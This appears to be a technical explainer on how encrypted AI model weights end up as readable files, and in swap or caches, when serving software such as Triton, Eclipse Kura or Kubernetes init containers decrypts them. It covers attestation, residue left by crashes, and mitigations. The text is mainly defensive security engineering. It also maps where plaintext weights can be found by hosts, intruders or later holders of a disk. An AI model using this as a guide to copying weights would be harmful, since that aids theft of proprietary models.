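# Decrypted model weight files left on disk, in tmpfs and in caches by AI serving software

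## How encrypted weights become readable in a running server

A trained AI model is stored as a folder of files that consist almost entirely of weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone with a complete copy of the weights can run the model on their own hardware. Companies that install a proprietary model on machines they do not control, or that worry about theft from their own machines, therefore often encrypt the stored weights.

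A server cannot compute with ciphertext, and much serving software can load weights only from an ordinary file. So a program decrypts the model, writes a readable (plaintext) copy to a disk, an in-memory file system, or a cache, and then starts the server, which opens the copy like any other file. The strength of the encryption has little effect on who can read this copy, which can remain long after the server has finished loading.

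### The weight file

Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba's Qwen team, is a convenient example. Its weights are public, but a secret model of the same size would take up the same space and load in the same way. Qwen3-32B has 32.8 billion parameters, according to the model page *Qwen3 32B GGUF*. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, the weights take up 65.6 billion bytes, which closely matches the 65.5 GB total for Qwen's repository on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. This is about 61 GiB in the binary units used for memory sizes.

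The weights are stored in 17 safetensors files, most of them 3.9 GB. Each file starts with a readable header that lists the name, shape and position of every tensor (an array of weights), followed by the raw numbers. The model also has a 728-byte configuration file, an index, and tokenizer files for converting text into the model's input units. Lower precision makes the weights considerably smaller. In ggml-org's *Qwen3-32B-GGUF*, the model takes up 34.8 GB in 8-bit form and 19.8 GB in 4-bit form. A thief who finds only the 4-bit file still has a working model.

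### Two kinds of encryption at rest

The phrase "encrypted at rest" covers two arrangements that keep out very different people.

In one arrangement, the storage service encrypts the files. Amazon's S3 has automatically encrypted every newly uploaded object since January 2023. AWS's *Protecting data with server-side encryption* explains that S3 encrypts data as it writes it to disk and decrypts it on access, so a user with the right permissions reads an encrypted object exactly as they would an unencrypted one. A presigned URL, a link that carries its own permission, works the same way. Customers can manage the keys themselves, which gives them separate key policies and a log of key use, but S3 still decrypts the data before returning it. Amazon's FSx file systems also encrypt and decrypt data transparently as it passes through. This encryption helps if someone carries a drive out of the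 data centre, but not against an account with permission to read the bucket or a program on a machine that mounts the file system.

In the other arrangement, the model owner encrypts the weights before handing them to any storage service. The service then stores and returns only ciphertext, even to its own administrators. Owners commonly use envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the weights and a second key, held in a key management service (KMS), encrypts the first. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, says this ciphertext can be stored with weaker protection than the place where it is decrypted. It also warns that a thief can keep stolen ciphertext and wait for the key to leak or the cipher to be broken, and that if the KMS is in the same cloud account as the storage, an attacker who gains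 administrator access to that account can edit the key policy and grant themselves decryption. Owner encryption then protects the weights hardly better than the storage service's own encryption.

Running the KMS on the owner's machine removes the risk of the policy edit, but the owner then has to build a secure key service, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call a challenging engineering task.

Weights also sometimes move from the stronger arrangement to the weaker one by accident, when a server decrypts an owner-encrypted model and writes the result to an encrypted volume.

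### From ciphertext to a running model

Inference, which means running a trained model on new inputs, needs fully decrypted weights. Techniques for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge them too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference. An owner can still control where the weights are decrypted.

The usual way to protect decrypted weights from the host is to run the server in a confidential VM, a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates. The host is the physical machine and the hypervisor that runs virtual machines on it, and the guest is the virtual machine itself. NVIDIA last updated its reference architecture for this, *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*, in June 2026. According to its *Introduction*, the design lets a model vendor deliver a fully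 encrypted model to a customer's own machines without giving up control of the weights, while the customer keeps its data away from the vendor.

With Qwen3-32B standing in for a proprietary model, the path in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* runs as follows:

1. The owner builds and signs the guest image, encrypts the 61 GiB of weights, and places the key in a KMS together with a policy that sets the conditions for its release.
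2. The ciphertext travels to the machine. It can sit inside the guest image, on storage that the guest mounts, or on a download service that the guest contacts after booting.
3. The operator of the machine configures the firmware, the host system and the GPU's confidential mode, then launches the guest.
4. A verifier sends the guest a nonce, a fresh value for one-time use. A client program in the guest collects signed evidence about the CPU, the GPU and the guest's own software, all bound to that nonce so that nobody can replay an old answer.
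5. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values. It rejects unexpected firmware, unexpected guest software, disabled security features and an unapproved GPU state.
6. A key broker confirms the requester's identity and the verifier's result, and sends the key into the guest over a secure channel.
7. The guest decrypts the weights, loads them, and starts accepting requests.

Steps 4 and 5 are attestation, and step 6 is key release. Hashes recorded during boot provide the evidence about the guest's software. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, changing the kernel, driver or inference server changes these hashes. The owner must then approve the new values before production keys become available again.

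The host carries the network traffic between the guest and the KMS, so the design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic protects the model key in transit with a temporary key pair. The guest puts the public key in its signed evidence, and the KMS encrypts the model key with that public key, so the host relays the encrypted model key but cannot use it. The CPU evidence matters as much as the GPU evidence because the GPU's protection depends on the CPU. Intel, which runs an attestation service, points out that the protected CPU environment establishes trust in the GPU and manages the data flowing to it.

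Loading the weights onto the GPU involves another round of encryption. An article in ACM Queue describes how the NVIDIA driver inside the guest sets up a secure channel to the GPU. For one Blackwell configuration, NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* describe a "bounce buffer", a memory area that stages the encrypted transfers. The weights of Qwen3-32B are thus decrypted twice, first in the guest's CPU memory with the owner's key and then on the GPU with a channel key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also sketch a design in which only the accelerator obtains the model key and the CPU passes along ciphertext it cannot read. NVIDIA's architecture instead releases the key to the virtual machine, so plaintext weights exist on the CPU side, at least briefly.

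How the guest should carry out step 7 remains largely open. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a container version of the design in which a component in the guest passes the key directly to the AI container. Software in the container may then decrypt the weights into its own memory, or it may write a decrypted file first, as the edge-computing framework Eclipse Kura does for NVIDIA's Triton inference server. NVIDIA's architecture allows temporary readable files inside the guest under certain conditions.

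### Who might read the weights

Whether a decrypted file matters depends on who could get at it. Four kinds of reader cover most cases:

- The host operator runs the physical machine, its hypervisor, its storage and its network. Anyone who has taken over an administrator's account there counts as the host operator too.
- Another workload shares the machine or a storage volume with the model server. A second container that mounts the same volume is the typical case, and it needs no malice, only read permission.
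- An intruder or faulty program inside the guest runs on the same side of the memory encryption as the model. The intruder may have exploited a bug in the inference server; the faulty program may be a backup agent that copies more than it should.
- A later holder comes into possession of a disk, a snapshot or a backup after the fact, perhaps years after the server has shut down.

In an ordinary virtual machine, the host operator can read the guest's memory, and therefore the weights, however they are loaded. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes the platform operator as trusted to launch the guest correctly and keep it available, but not trusted with unencrypted weights, model keys or decrypted memory. It lists protections against a host administrator reading guest memory, an attacker copying unencrypted weights from the disk, and ordinary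 debugging tools attached from outside.

The memory encryption also protects a guest from other workloads running outside it. The container version runs each pod, a group of containers managed by the Kubernetes cluster manager, in its own virtual machine. Containers in the same pod share a guest, so the memory encryption does not separate them from each other.

Protection against someone who later obtains the storage is less certain. NVIDIA leaves storage outside its container design and says applications should use suitable confidential storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic likewise limit their paper to the inference computation and warn that insecure backups may compromise the model's confidentiality.

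### What confidential computing does not cover

Confidential computing was never designed to stop an intruder inside the guest from reading the weights. NVIDIA says the architecture does not protect against vulnerable inference code inside the confidential VM, a malicious guest image from the model provider, a compromised key-release administrator, side channels or physical attack. Attestation establishes that the approved software started on approved hardware, so approved software that has a bug will still pass.

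Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that a flaw in the code that parses inputs could let an attacker run programs inside the protected environment, and that flaws in the Linux kernel, Docker or PyTorch also endanger it. If an owner withdraws a guest image because of a security flaw but forgets to remove its measurements from the key policy, an attacker can still start the old image, pass attestation without forging anything, and exploit the flaw once the image receives the key.

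NVIDIA says its architecture does not protect against physical attacks, a limitation that probably matters most for the most valuable models. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights defines five security levels and, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise it, requires protection against physical attacks for the top two.

Outsiders also have trouble checking how well the rest works, because NVIDIA's system is proprietary and public specifications are lacking. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) therefore had to piece together the GPU side from scattered sources. Claims that the host never sees plaintext are best read as descriptions of the design.

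A confidential VM is still useful, but the guest needs its own defences. According to the documentation for NVIDIA FLARE, a toolkit for training models across several organisations, a confidential VM alone is not enough to protect a model. The design in NVIDIA FLARE's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing* removes shell access, closes all network ports except listed ones, and confines data to encrypted disk partitions whose keys arrive only after attestation.

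### Why a file is worse than memory

Whether plaintext weights take the form of a file matters quite a lot, even if they must exist inside the guest anyway.

A decrypted copy of Qwen3-32B on a file system is a complete folder that standard libraries can load. It contains 17 weight files with recognisable names, along with the index and configuration, and a program needs only read permission to copy it. In a running server, the same weights are in the buffers of one process and on one or more GPUs, and they may be split up or rearranged for speed. Reading them there normally requires the right to inspect another process, and the pieces must then be reassembled. An intruder who controls the server process already has access to its memory. Many less serious faults, such as a wrong file permission or a bug that discloses files, expose files but not process memory.

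A file on disk also lasts longer than a process's memory, which the operating system takes back when the process ends. The file survives a restart and remains until someone deletes it. Plaintext weights that remain in storage after the step that needed them has finished are residue. Ordinary maintenance spreads this residue because backup tools copy the files they find. These tools do not copy process memory, although a virtual machine snapshot that includes memory would.

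Tmpfs is a Linux file system that keeps its files in memory. The Linux kernel documentation's *Tmpfs* notes that unmounting it loses everything stored there, which makes it an attractive place for a decrypted model. By default, however, the kernel may move tmpfs contents to swap space, which is usually on a disk. Administrators can prevent this by mounting tmpfs with the "noswap" option.

The other is the page cache, where the kernel keeps the contents of recently used files in memory. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Page Cache*, normal reads and writes go through it, and so does memory mapping, which makes a file's contents appear as part of a process's memory. A program can bypass the cache only by explicitly asking to. O'Reilly's *The Page Cache* explains that while enough memory is free, cached contents stay for an indefinite time and other processes can reuse them. A server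 that reads a decrypted file from disk in the normal way therefore leaves a second copy of at least part of it in memory, outside its own buffers.

Size limits the use of tmpfs as well. The example launch commands in NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* give the guest 64 GiB of memory. By default, a tmpfs can use at most half of that, enough for about half of Qwen3-32B. Raising the limit to fit the model's full 61 GiB would leave 3 GiB for everything else, and according to the Linux kernel documentation, an oversized tmpfs can deadlock the machine. The server that NVIDIA used for validation has about 1.5 TB of memory, which is enough for a larger guest, but the operator has to assign the guest far more memory than the example does.

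## Decrypting to a file before the server loads it

In decrypt-to-file, software writes a decrypted copy of a protected model to a file before the server loads it. At least two vendors of software for edge devices, Eurotech and Thistle, document this as their way of running protected models. The reasons for it mostly concern how servers load models.

### Why servers expect files

For example, an operator starts Triton, NVIDIA's open-source inference server, with the path to a model repository. NVIDIA's *Model Repository* prescribes how to arrange the folders and files inside. A backend, which is a plug-in for one framework such as TensorFlow or PyTorch, reads the weights. According to interface comments on Docs.rs, a site that hosts documentation for Rust packages, the backend gets the location of the model's files from Triton. A backend that works this way can't use a block of memory that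 holds decrypted weights, because it looks for files.

Many models also consist of several files that depend on each other. The TensorFlow model in Eclipse Kura's instructions has a configuration file for Triton and a numbered version folder, which contains the computation graph, the weights, an index to the weights and some metadata. Developers would have to change how each framework finds these files to pass them to the server in memory, but writing the folder to disk requires no changes.

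A safetensors loader reads the file's header first and can then jump to the tensors it needs, which saves time when several GPUs each load part of a large model. If the owner encrypts the whole file, the header is encrypted too, and the loader cannot find where any tensor begins. Encrypting each tensor separately avoids this, but only works with a loader that can decrypt tensors. With any other loader, another program has to restore the original file first.

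### Eclipse Kura and Eurotech ESF

Eclipse Kura is an open-source Java framework for edge gateways, the small computers that connect machines and sensors in the field to a cloud service. Eurotech sells a supported edition called Everyware Software Framework (ESF). Both can start and manage a Triton server on the gateway. According to the Eclipse Foundation (2023), Kura gained its interface for inference servers in release 5.1.0 of March 2022. Eclipse Kura's release notes list model encryption as an addition to the Triton component. Eurotech still maintains the component and included a fix for it in *ESF 7.6.2*.

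The procedure in Eclipse Kura's *Nvidia™ Triton Server Inference Engine* runs as follows:

1. The developer tests the model folder on an ordinary Triton server, without encryption.
2. The developer packs the folder into a zip archive and encrypts the archive with a password, using the AES-256 cipher and the OpenPGP file format. The result goes to the gateway by any convenient route.
3. The operator enters the password in the settings of Kura's Triton component.
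4. Kura decrypts the model into a temporary subfolder that only Kura, the inference server and the root user have permission to open.
5. Triton loads the model from the subfolder.
6. Kura removes the decrypted model.

Eurotech's *Nvidia™ Triton Server inference engine* describes the same procedure for ESF in nearly the same words. According to both manuals, the stored model stays protected "at all times" and the decrypted copy is removed "as soon as the model is correctly loaded into memory". The archive does stay encrypted, but a readable copy also exists during part of every startup.

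Encryption works only with a Triton server on the gateway itself, either as a native program or in a container. Kura has to put the decrypted folder where the server can open it, and with a remote server it would have to send the plaintext over the network.

Kura also requires the same password for every model in the repository. If a gateway runs models from two suppliers, the suppliers must share a password, and either could decrypt the other's archive. Replacing a leaked password requires re-encrypting every model that uses it and updating every gateway.

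The gateway has to store this password to start unattended. Eclipse Kura encrypts password settings with a separate key, and uses a well-known default key if the operator has not supplied one. Newer versions look first for a credential from systemd, the Linux service manager, and then for a Java setting, but they still fall back on a well-known default. If Kura treats the model password as such a setting, which seems likely but is unconfirmed, an operator who never supplied a key has protected the password with a key that anybody can look up. A thief with a copy of the gateway's disk could then decrypt the archive even if no decrypted files were left on it. Neither manual mentions attestation, so the gateway does not have to prove what software it is running before it can use the password.

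### What a crash can leave on the gateway

The order of steps above is based only on the two manuals, not on Kura's source code. The code is public, and reading it would answer several of the questions that follow.

NVIDIA's *Model Management* forbids removing a model's files while Triton is loading it and allows removal once the model has loaded completely, so the plaintext must exist at least until then. A program that controls Triton through its C interface can time the removal precisely, because the load call does not return until the model has loaded or failed to load, as NVIDIA's *Function TRITONSERVER_ServerLoadModel* specifies. A backend first initialises the model and then each instance of it, for example one per GPU. If every instance reads the files, they have to stay until the last one has finished.

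Suppose now that the gateway loses power, or that the kernel kills Kura because memory has run out. Java programs can register clean-up code for a normal shutdown, but that code does not run after a forced kill or a power failure. What remains depends on the moment:

- If Kura dies during decryption, part of the folder remains. A complete plaintext zip file may remain too, unless Kura unpacks the archive as it decrypts. Clean-up code that deletes only the folder would miss it.
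- If Kura dies while Triton is loading, the complete folder remains. Triton may finish loading anyway, with nobody left to delete the files.
- If Kura dies between the end of loading and the removal, the complete folder remains and Triton may carry on serving, especially in a container. The model answers requests normally, so the operator has little reason to look for leftover files.

A failed load could have the same effect without any crash. According to the manual, Kura removes the files once a model has loaded correctly, but the manual does not cover the files of a model that fails to load. A load may fail because the backend rejects the configuration or the GPU runs out of memory. Kura also stops slow operations, including loading, with an error when they exceed a time limit, and a large model on slow storage could reach that limit on every attempt. If each attempt created a new subfolder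 and left the old one in place, the copies would accumulate.

An operator can test for all this by killing Kura during a load, restarting it, and searching for the decrypted files. The simple fix is to have Kura delete leftover files each time it starts, before it decrypts anything, and after every load, including failed ones. If the decrypted folder is in the service's runtime directory, systemd can also remove it whenever the service stops, including after a crash.

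Thistle makes software that updates and secures embedded devices. When an application asks for a model, Thistle's client program decrypts it and writes it to a path the application supplies, which in Thistle's example is a folder under /tmp. The application then loads the model from there. The instructions for decrypting on the device don't include a deletion step, so a developer who follows them exactly will leave the decrypted model in /tmp.

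For one edge board, Thistle adds a signature check before decryption, which detects tampering with the encrypted file. The check cannot detect changes to the decrypted file before the application loads it. Decrypting to a file therefore exposes the model to alteration as well as copying.

### Triton's repository agents and load requests

Triton can also decrypt models through a repository agent, without an outside manager such as Kura. A repository agent is a plug-in that runs when Triton loads or unloads a model. NVIDIA names decryption as one of its uses, but the operator supplies the decryption code.

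A Triton header file with a 2021 copyright date, reproduced in Docs.rs' *tritonserver-rs 0.4.0*, lists the functions involved. For each model that an agent handles, Triton keeps the model's location, its configuration and the agent's own settings. On loading or unloading the model, Triton calls the agent with a code for the current stage. Judging by the function names, a decrypting agent would work like this:

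1. The agent reads the encrypted model from its original location.
2. It requests a writable location from Triton through `AcquireMutableLocation`.
3. It writes the decrypted files there.
4. It calls `SetLocation`, so that Triton uses the new location in place of the original one.

When the backend requests the model's location, it receives the new one and loads ordinary files from there. The agent automates decryption to a file, but the plaintext file still exists.

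Another function, `DeleteMutableLocation`, removes the writable location. The header declares the function but doesn't include its code, so it is unclear who calls it and when. The plaintext may exist for only a minute or two if the location is deleted once loading ends, but if deletion waits until Triton unloads the model, the plaintext remains for as long as the model is in service, possibly months. An agent should delete the location as soon as the backend has finished with the files, then check that the folder is gone.

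Triton loads an agent as a library into its own process, so a Triton crash also stops the code that should delete the decrypted files. Kura is a separate program and can survive a Triton crash, but it then has to detect the crash and delete the folder. An agent also needs the decryption key inside the server process, where a bug in the server might expose it.

Triton's load request can also carry the model's files, but this probably doesn't keep them out of storage. Backends need a file location, so Triton most likely writes the received files to a temporary directory before it calls the backend. This is an inference from the backend interface, and an operator can check it by watching file activity during a request. Until someone has checked the version in use, it is safer to assume that sending the files this way also puts plaintext in storage. The client that sends them also needs its own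 decrypted copy, and its connection to Triton needs to be encrypted.

### Start-up containers

On Kubernetes, an operator can decrypt the model in an init container, which runs to completion before the pod's main containers start. The init container gets the ciphertext and the key, writes the decrypted model to a volume shared with the server container, and exits. The server then reads the model from the volume as an ordinary model folder, ideally with read-only access. The advantage is that the server image needs no decryption code and the server never handles the key.

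The container that wrote the decrypted files exits before the server begins to load them, so it cannot delete them afterwards. The operator has to have another container or the server itself delete them, and whichever does so needs write access to the volume.

If the server container crashes, Kubernetes normally restarts it without running the init container again. If the decrypted files are gone, the new server process finds an empty folder and fails. The easy solution is to leave the files in place, and many operators probably do this. The plaintext then stays on a temporary pod volume until Kubernetes removes the pod. On a persistent volume, it can remain after the pod is removed.

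A safer version replaces the whole pod after a crash, so that the init container decrypts the model again. Recovery is then slower, and it fails if the key service is unavailable.

### Encrypted container images

The owner can also encrypt the package used to distribute the model. *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes such a design, which the software company Red Hat is exploring with the open-source project Tinfoil. Red Hat presents it as work in progress, not as part of a supported product.

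The model provider puts the weights in a container image, encrypts and signs the image, and publishes it. A confidential VM then goes through attestation, as in NVIDIA's design. Red Hat also wants the end user to verify, before sending any data, that the VM runs the approved model and inference code. The VM may pull the encrypted image and receive the provider's private key only after both checks. The image is decrypted "only inside the TEE's encrypted memory region". The TEE (trusted execution environment) here is the confidential VM.

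That phrase does not rule out a decrypted file. A container image is a packed set of files, which a container runtime normally unpacks into a file system before the container's programs start. If this file system is in the VM's encrypted memory, Red Hat's description is accurate, but the weights are still in a folder that any program with read permission can copy. The description would also be accurate if the server decrypted the weights straight into its own buffers. Red Hat does not specify which it means, but the choice of a container image makes a memory-backed file system more likely.

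The memory encryption shuts out the host operator either way, so the distinction matters mainly for an intruder in the guest.

A container runtime on the host could decrypt the same kind of image if it had the key, and would then normally unpack readable layers onto the host's disk. Runtimes keep unpacked layers to start the next container faster, so the plaintext could remain there after the container is removed. Red Hat avoids this by pulling the image inside the confidential VM.

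### Decrypting mounts

A decrypting mount gives the server a path to readable files while the storage device holds only ciphertext. The Linux kernel's dm-crypt does this for a whole disk or partition, decrypting each block as a program reads it. The program gocryptfs works on individual files, keeping encrypted versions in one folder and presenting readable versions at a second path.

In both cases the server opens what appears to be an ordinary safetensors file. It can read the header and jump to a particular tensor, and the mount decrypts only the blocks needed. This allows partial loading, which an encrypted archive of the whole model does not. However, the owner has to deliver the weights as an encrypted disk image or a gocryptfs folder.

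A crash leaves much less decrypted data behind than it does with decrypt-to-file. If the power fails, the mount disappears and the disk holds only ciphertext. The system needs the key again to reopen the files. The encrypted partitions in NVIDIA FLARE's design have the same advantage.

If the server crashes but nothing else does, the mount stays open, and any program with permission can keep reading the model through it. A backup tool that copies files from the mount produces plaintext copies. The page cache may also hold decrypted blocks. By default, gocryptfs lets only the user who created the mount open the files, which helps if the server runs under that account and few other programs do. A dm-crypt volume has no such default, so its file system permissions determine who can read the model.

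The operator can close this path by unmounting the file system that holds the decrypted files after the server has loaded them. Unmounting normally fails on Linux while a process is still using the file system, so a failure suggests that the server has kept the files open or mapped into memory.

A mount can also improve decrypt-to-file where the server or the packaging rules out anything better. The operator creates a dm-crypt volume with a random key that exists only in memory, and puts the temporary folder on it. Kura, an init container or a Triton agent can still write plaintext to that folder. A power failure erases the key, so whatever the program left on the disk is unreadable. This deals with most of the residue from power failures, but it doesn't protect against an intruder while the machine is running, and it adds some work for the processor.

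### A single start, with a crash, a restart and a scale-up

The timeline below follows a procedure like Kura's for a model the size of Qwen3-32B, with 65.5 GB of weights. It assumes storage that reads and writes 1 GB per second, decryption that is at least as fast, and a program that unpacks the archive directly into an ordinary folder on disk. Real speeds vary a lot.

| Time | Step | Plaintext on disk | After a power failure at this point |
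|---|---|---|---|
| Before the start | The encrypted archive waits on disk | None | Only ciphertext remains |
| 0 to 66 seconds | The program decrypts the archive | Grows from nothing to 65.5 GB | A partial copy remains |
| 66 to 131 seconds | The server loads the files | Complete copy | The complete copy remains |
| 131 seconds | The program deletes the folder | Disappears from the folder tree | Some or all of the files may remain |
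| After 131 seconds | The server answers requests | No visible files | No visible files, and the next start begins from ciphertext |

In this example, a clean start exposes plaintext files for a little over two minutes, and a complete copy for about half that time. If the program misses one deletion and nobody notices for a month, the files are exposed for as long as in about 20,000 clean starts. Ensuring that files are also deleted after failures therefore reduces exposure much more than shortening the load time.

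Each time the server restarts, the program needs the key again and writes another 65.5 GB of plaintext. If the server crashes shortly after every load and restarts automatically, readable weights will be on the disk most of the time, even if every deletion works.

If ten servers start on ten machines, each writes its own decrypted copy of the weights, for a total of 655 GB of plaintext, and any of the machines could crash before deleting its copy. An operator can avoid the repeated decryption by having all ten servers load one decrypted copy from a shared volume. But then no server can safely delete the copy after loading it, because another may be about to start. The plaintext has to stay on the volume for as long as the service might need another server, and someone could read it from any machine that mounts the volume.

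## Disk, tmpfs and shared volumes: who can read the decrypted file

Who can read a decrypted model folder depends on where the program writes it. The table covers the common locations. In the table, "with permission" includes root (the administrator account), which can open any file.

| Location of the decrypted files | Host operator | Another workload | Intruder in the guest or server | Later holder of the storage |
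|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary disk, ordinary host | Yes | With permission | With permission | Yes |
| Unencrypted disk of a confidential VM | Yes | If the host lets it open the disk | With permission | Yes |
| Confidential VM's disk with a throwaway key | No | Only containers in the same guest | With permission | No, once the key is gone |
| Tmpfs, ordinary host | Yes | With permission | With permission | Only through swap |
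| Tmpfs, confidential VM | Only through swap | Only containers in the same guest | With permission | Only through swap |
| Volume shared with the host or other pods | Yes | If it mounts the volume | With permission | Yes, if the volume is on a disk |

An intruder who has permission to open the decrypted files can read them on disk, in tmpfs or on a shared volume. The choice of location mostly affects whether the host operator and whoever gets the storage later can read them.

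### Ordinary disks

Operators sometimes use an ordinary disk without meaning to. In Kubernetes, an init container usually passes files to the server through an emptyDir, a volume that starts out empty and lasts as long as the pod. By default, an emptyDir is stored on whatever storage backs the machine, which may be a disk, an SSD or network storage, according to Kubernetes' *Volumes*. While the pod exists, the machine's administrator or a backup tool with enough permission can read the files.

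A confidential VM with an unencrypted disk is worse, because the operator may believe the weights are protected. *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) points out that the hardware protects only data in use. The SSD, its controller and the software that connects them to the guest belong to the cloud provider, which can read or alter anything the guest stores in plaintext.

The host can read the data even before it reaches the disk. Storage devices cannot access the guest's encrypted memory directly, so the guest copies outgoing data to a bounce buffer in unencrypted shared memory. If the guest writes 65.5 GB of decrypted weights to such a disk, all of it passes through memory the host can read. Deleting the file a minute later doesn't help if the host has already copied the data.

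A product that runs confidential VMs may not encrypt their disks. Red Hat's *Technology Previews* for release 1.7 of OpenShift sandboxed containers lists as a limitation that the confidential VM's root file system is neither encrypted nor integrity-protected. That release is old, but disk encryption is still worth checking in any current product, even on newer hardware. The TDISP protocol will let approved devices work directly with a guest's encrypted memory, but Sommer and colleagues note that it does not protect the data once it is stored.

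### Guest disks with a throwaway key

A confidential VM can safely use the provider's disk if the guest encrypts all data before it leaves guest memory. As with the dm-crypt volume described earlier, the guest can encrypt a temporary model folder with a random key held only in memory, so the key disappears when the VM stops.

Confidential Containers, an open-source project that runs Kubernetes pods in confidential VMs, offers encrypted storage for temporary data. In *Trust No One*, Bombo says it is meant for short-lived data that doesn't fit in memory, which also describes a decrypted model. The host creates a block device (a virtual disk) and passes it to the VM, and the guest encrypts and formats it. Containers in the same pod can share the resulting file system.

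*Secure mount with Block Device*, a guide from the same project, gives the settings. The request marks the device as "empty", so a component in the guest initialises and encrypts it. The request also omits the key, so the component generates a random one. The server then uses the device as an ordinary folder. Anjuna's *Security overview of an AMD SEV Confidential VM’s ephemeral disk* describes a similar commercial design, in which the disk's encryption settings stay in the VM's protected memory.

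The guest must set up the encryption itself. Red Hat's *Confidential virtual machine storage attack scenarios* (2026) describes an attacker who prepares an encrypted volume and gives it to the VM. The volume looks encrypted, but the attacker knows the key and can read whatever the guest writes to it. For a scratch disk, the defence is to have the guest replace any existing encryption with its own, using a new key, and to stop the host from changing that setting. Bombo says the main challenge of the design is the security policy at the VM boundary.

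Disk encryption shuts out the host operator but slows reads. Sommer and colleagues measured reads in a VM protected by SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential VMs. The VM read 6.56 GB per second without disk encryption and 4.10 GB per second with LUKS, the standard Linux format for encrypted disks. At those rates, reading the 65.5 GB of Qwen3-32B takes 10 seconds from the plain disk and 16 seconds from the encrypted one, which is a small delay per start for that protection.

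Ordinary disk encryption hides the data but doesn't reliably detect changes to it, so a malicious host could still damage the weights. The Confidential Containers guide includes an integrity option that is off by default and, according to the guide, reduces input and output performance by more than 30%. In read tests by Sommer and colleagues, LUKS with an integrity hash was as fast as LUKS alone in the confidential VM, although processor use rose from 46% to 68%. In an ordinary VM, the hash cut throughput by over 40%. Decrypt-to-file also has to write the whole model, which these tests didn't measure, so the guide's figure may be more accurate for that step.

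### How tmpfs works, and when it reaches a disk

According to the Linux kernel documentation, tmpfs keeps files entirely in the page cache and, optionally, in swap. The kernel can discard cached pages of a file on disk because it can read them again later. It has no other copy of a tmpfs file, so when memory runs short it can free the file's pages only by writing them to swap.

Decrypted weights in tmpfs reach a disk when the machine has swap on a disk, the tmpfs mount allows swapping, and memory runs short. Loading a large model can easily cause the shortage. If nobody deletes the decrypted files after loading, the kernel is also likely to swap them out, since no program is using them.

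According to the documentation, some people mount tmpfs on /tmp and pair it with a large swap partition. On such a machine, a program that decrypts to /tmp, as in Thistle's example, appears to keep the model in memory, but the kernel may swap much of it to disk. If /tmp is an ordinary folder, the program writes the whole model to disk.

The noswap option keeps a tmpfs out of swap, but an operator has to set it when first mounting the file system because a remount cannot change it. With noswap set, the kernel cannot move the files to swap under memory pressure, so it is more likely to kill programs if the mount is too large. The option covers only the files in that mount, and the kernel can still swap the server's own buffers, which contain the same weights but are ordinary process memory. Turning off swap for the whole machine, or encrypting it with a random key, covers both the files and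 the buffers.

Kubernetes' *Swap memory management* says the option arrived in Linux 6.3, while Linux man-pages' *tmpfs(5)* says 6.4. The second is probably right, because the patch that added the option to the manual, *tmpfs.5* (Chamberlain, 2023), names the kernel change and the version that included it. Some distributions have also added the option to older kernels, so checking the mount's actual options is more reliable than relying on the kernel version.

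Kubernetes automates most of the work of keeping tmpfs files out of swap. An emptyDir volume whose medium is "Memory" is a tmpfs, and kubelet, the Kubernetes program that manages each machine, mounts it with the noswap option where the kernel supports it. By default, kubelet also won't start on a Linux machine that has swap enabled. If the operator overrides this, pods still get no swap unless the operator changes a second setting.

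On an older kernel that lacks noswap, kubelet logs a warning and carries on. Kubernetes' *Security For Linux Nodes* (2025) confirms that data in memory-backed volumes can then be written to persistent storage. Kubernetes recommends encrypted swap but leaves the administrator to set it up. Programs outside Kubernetes, such as services started by systemd, can use swap even where pods cannot, so a decryption service running directly on the machine needs its own swap settings.

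On an ordinary host, tmpfs does not protect decrypted files from the host operator, because the machine's root user can open them while they exist, even in a pod's private volume. Other users' access depends on the file permissions, and the person who mounts the tmpfs can set its owner and mode so that only the decryption program and the server have access. Tmpfs helps protect the files from someone who later obtains the disk, provided that swap is off, encrypted or disabled for the mount.

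### Tmpfs inside a confidential VM

In a confidential VM, tmpfs files are in guest memory, so the hardware encrypts them. On AMD processors, how well they are protected depends on which generation of SEV the VM uses. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, lists protection against a hypervisor reading VM memory for every generation. SEV-SNP, a later generation, added protection against a hypervisor that remaps, replays or corrupts memory pages, after researchers had demonstrated practical attacks on its predecessors.

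*SNPGuard* (Wilke and Scopelliti, 2024) describes a tool that starts and attests SEV-SNP VMs. In one of its modes, the VM's disk is unencrypted and read-only, and the guest checks it for tampering. Parts of the file system that need to be writable are mounted as tmpfs, so new data stays in protected memory. The host operator can read the disk, but it holds nothing secret.

Software often writes files in places the operator didn't expect. If every writable folder is in protected memory, any stray plaintext copy of the weights is there too, so the host can't read it and it disappears when the VM shuts down.

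Swap can expose a decrypted file in tmpfs to the host. A guest's swap space is normally on a virtual disk that the host provides. When the guest swaps out a tmpfs page, it copies the page from encrypted memory to that disk, where the host can read it unless the guest encrypts its swap. The simplest fix is to give the guest no swap.

### The SysTEX comparison

*End-to-End Confidentiality with SEV-SNP Leveraging In-Memory Storage* (Brescia, Colonnelli and colleagues, SysTEX workshop, 2025) builds on SNPGuard and measures how much time tmpfs saves compared with disk encryption. Its framework runs a Docker container entirely from tmpfs. The owner checks the attestation report, sends the data over SSH, runs the container, and collects the results before shutting down.

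The tests compared three SEV-SNP VMs, each with 32 virtual processors and 32 GiB of memory. One used a plain virtual disk, one a disk encrypted with LUKS, and one tmpfs. The first tests used 4 kB blocks and direct I/O, which bypasses the page cache. Tmpfs was nearly 14 times as fast as the encrypted disk for reads and about 70 times as fast for writes. It was about six times as fast as the plain disk for reads.

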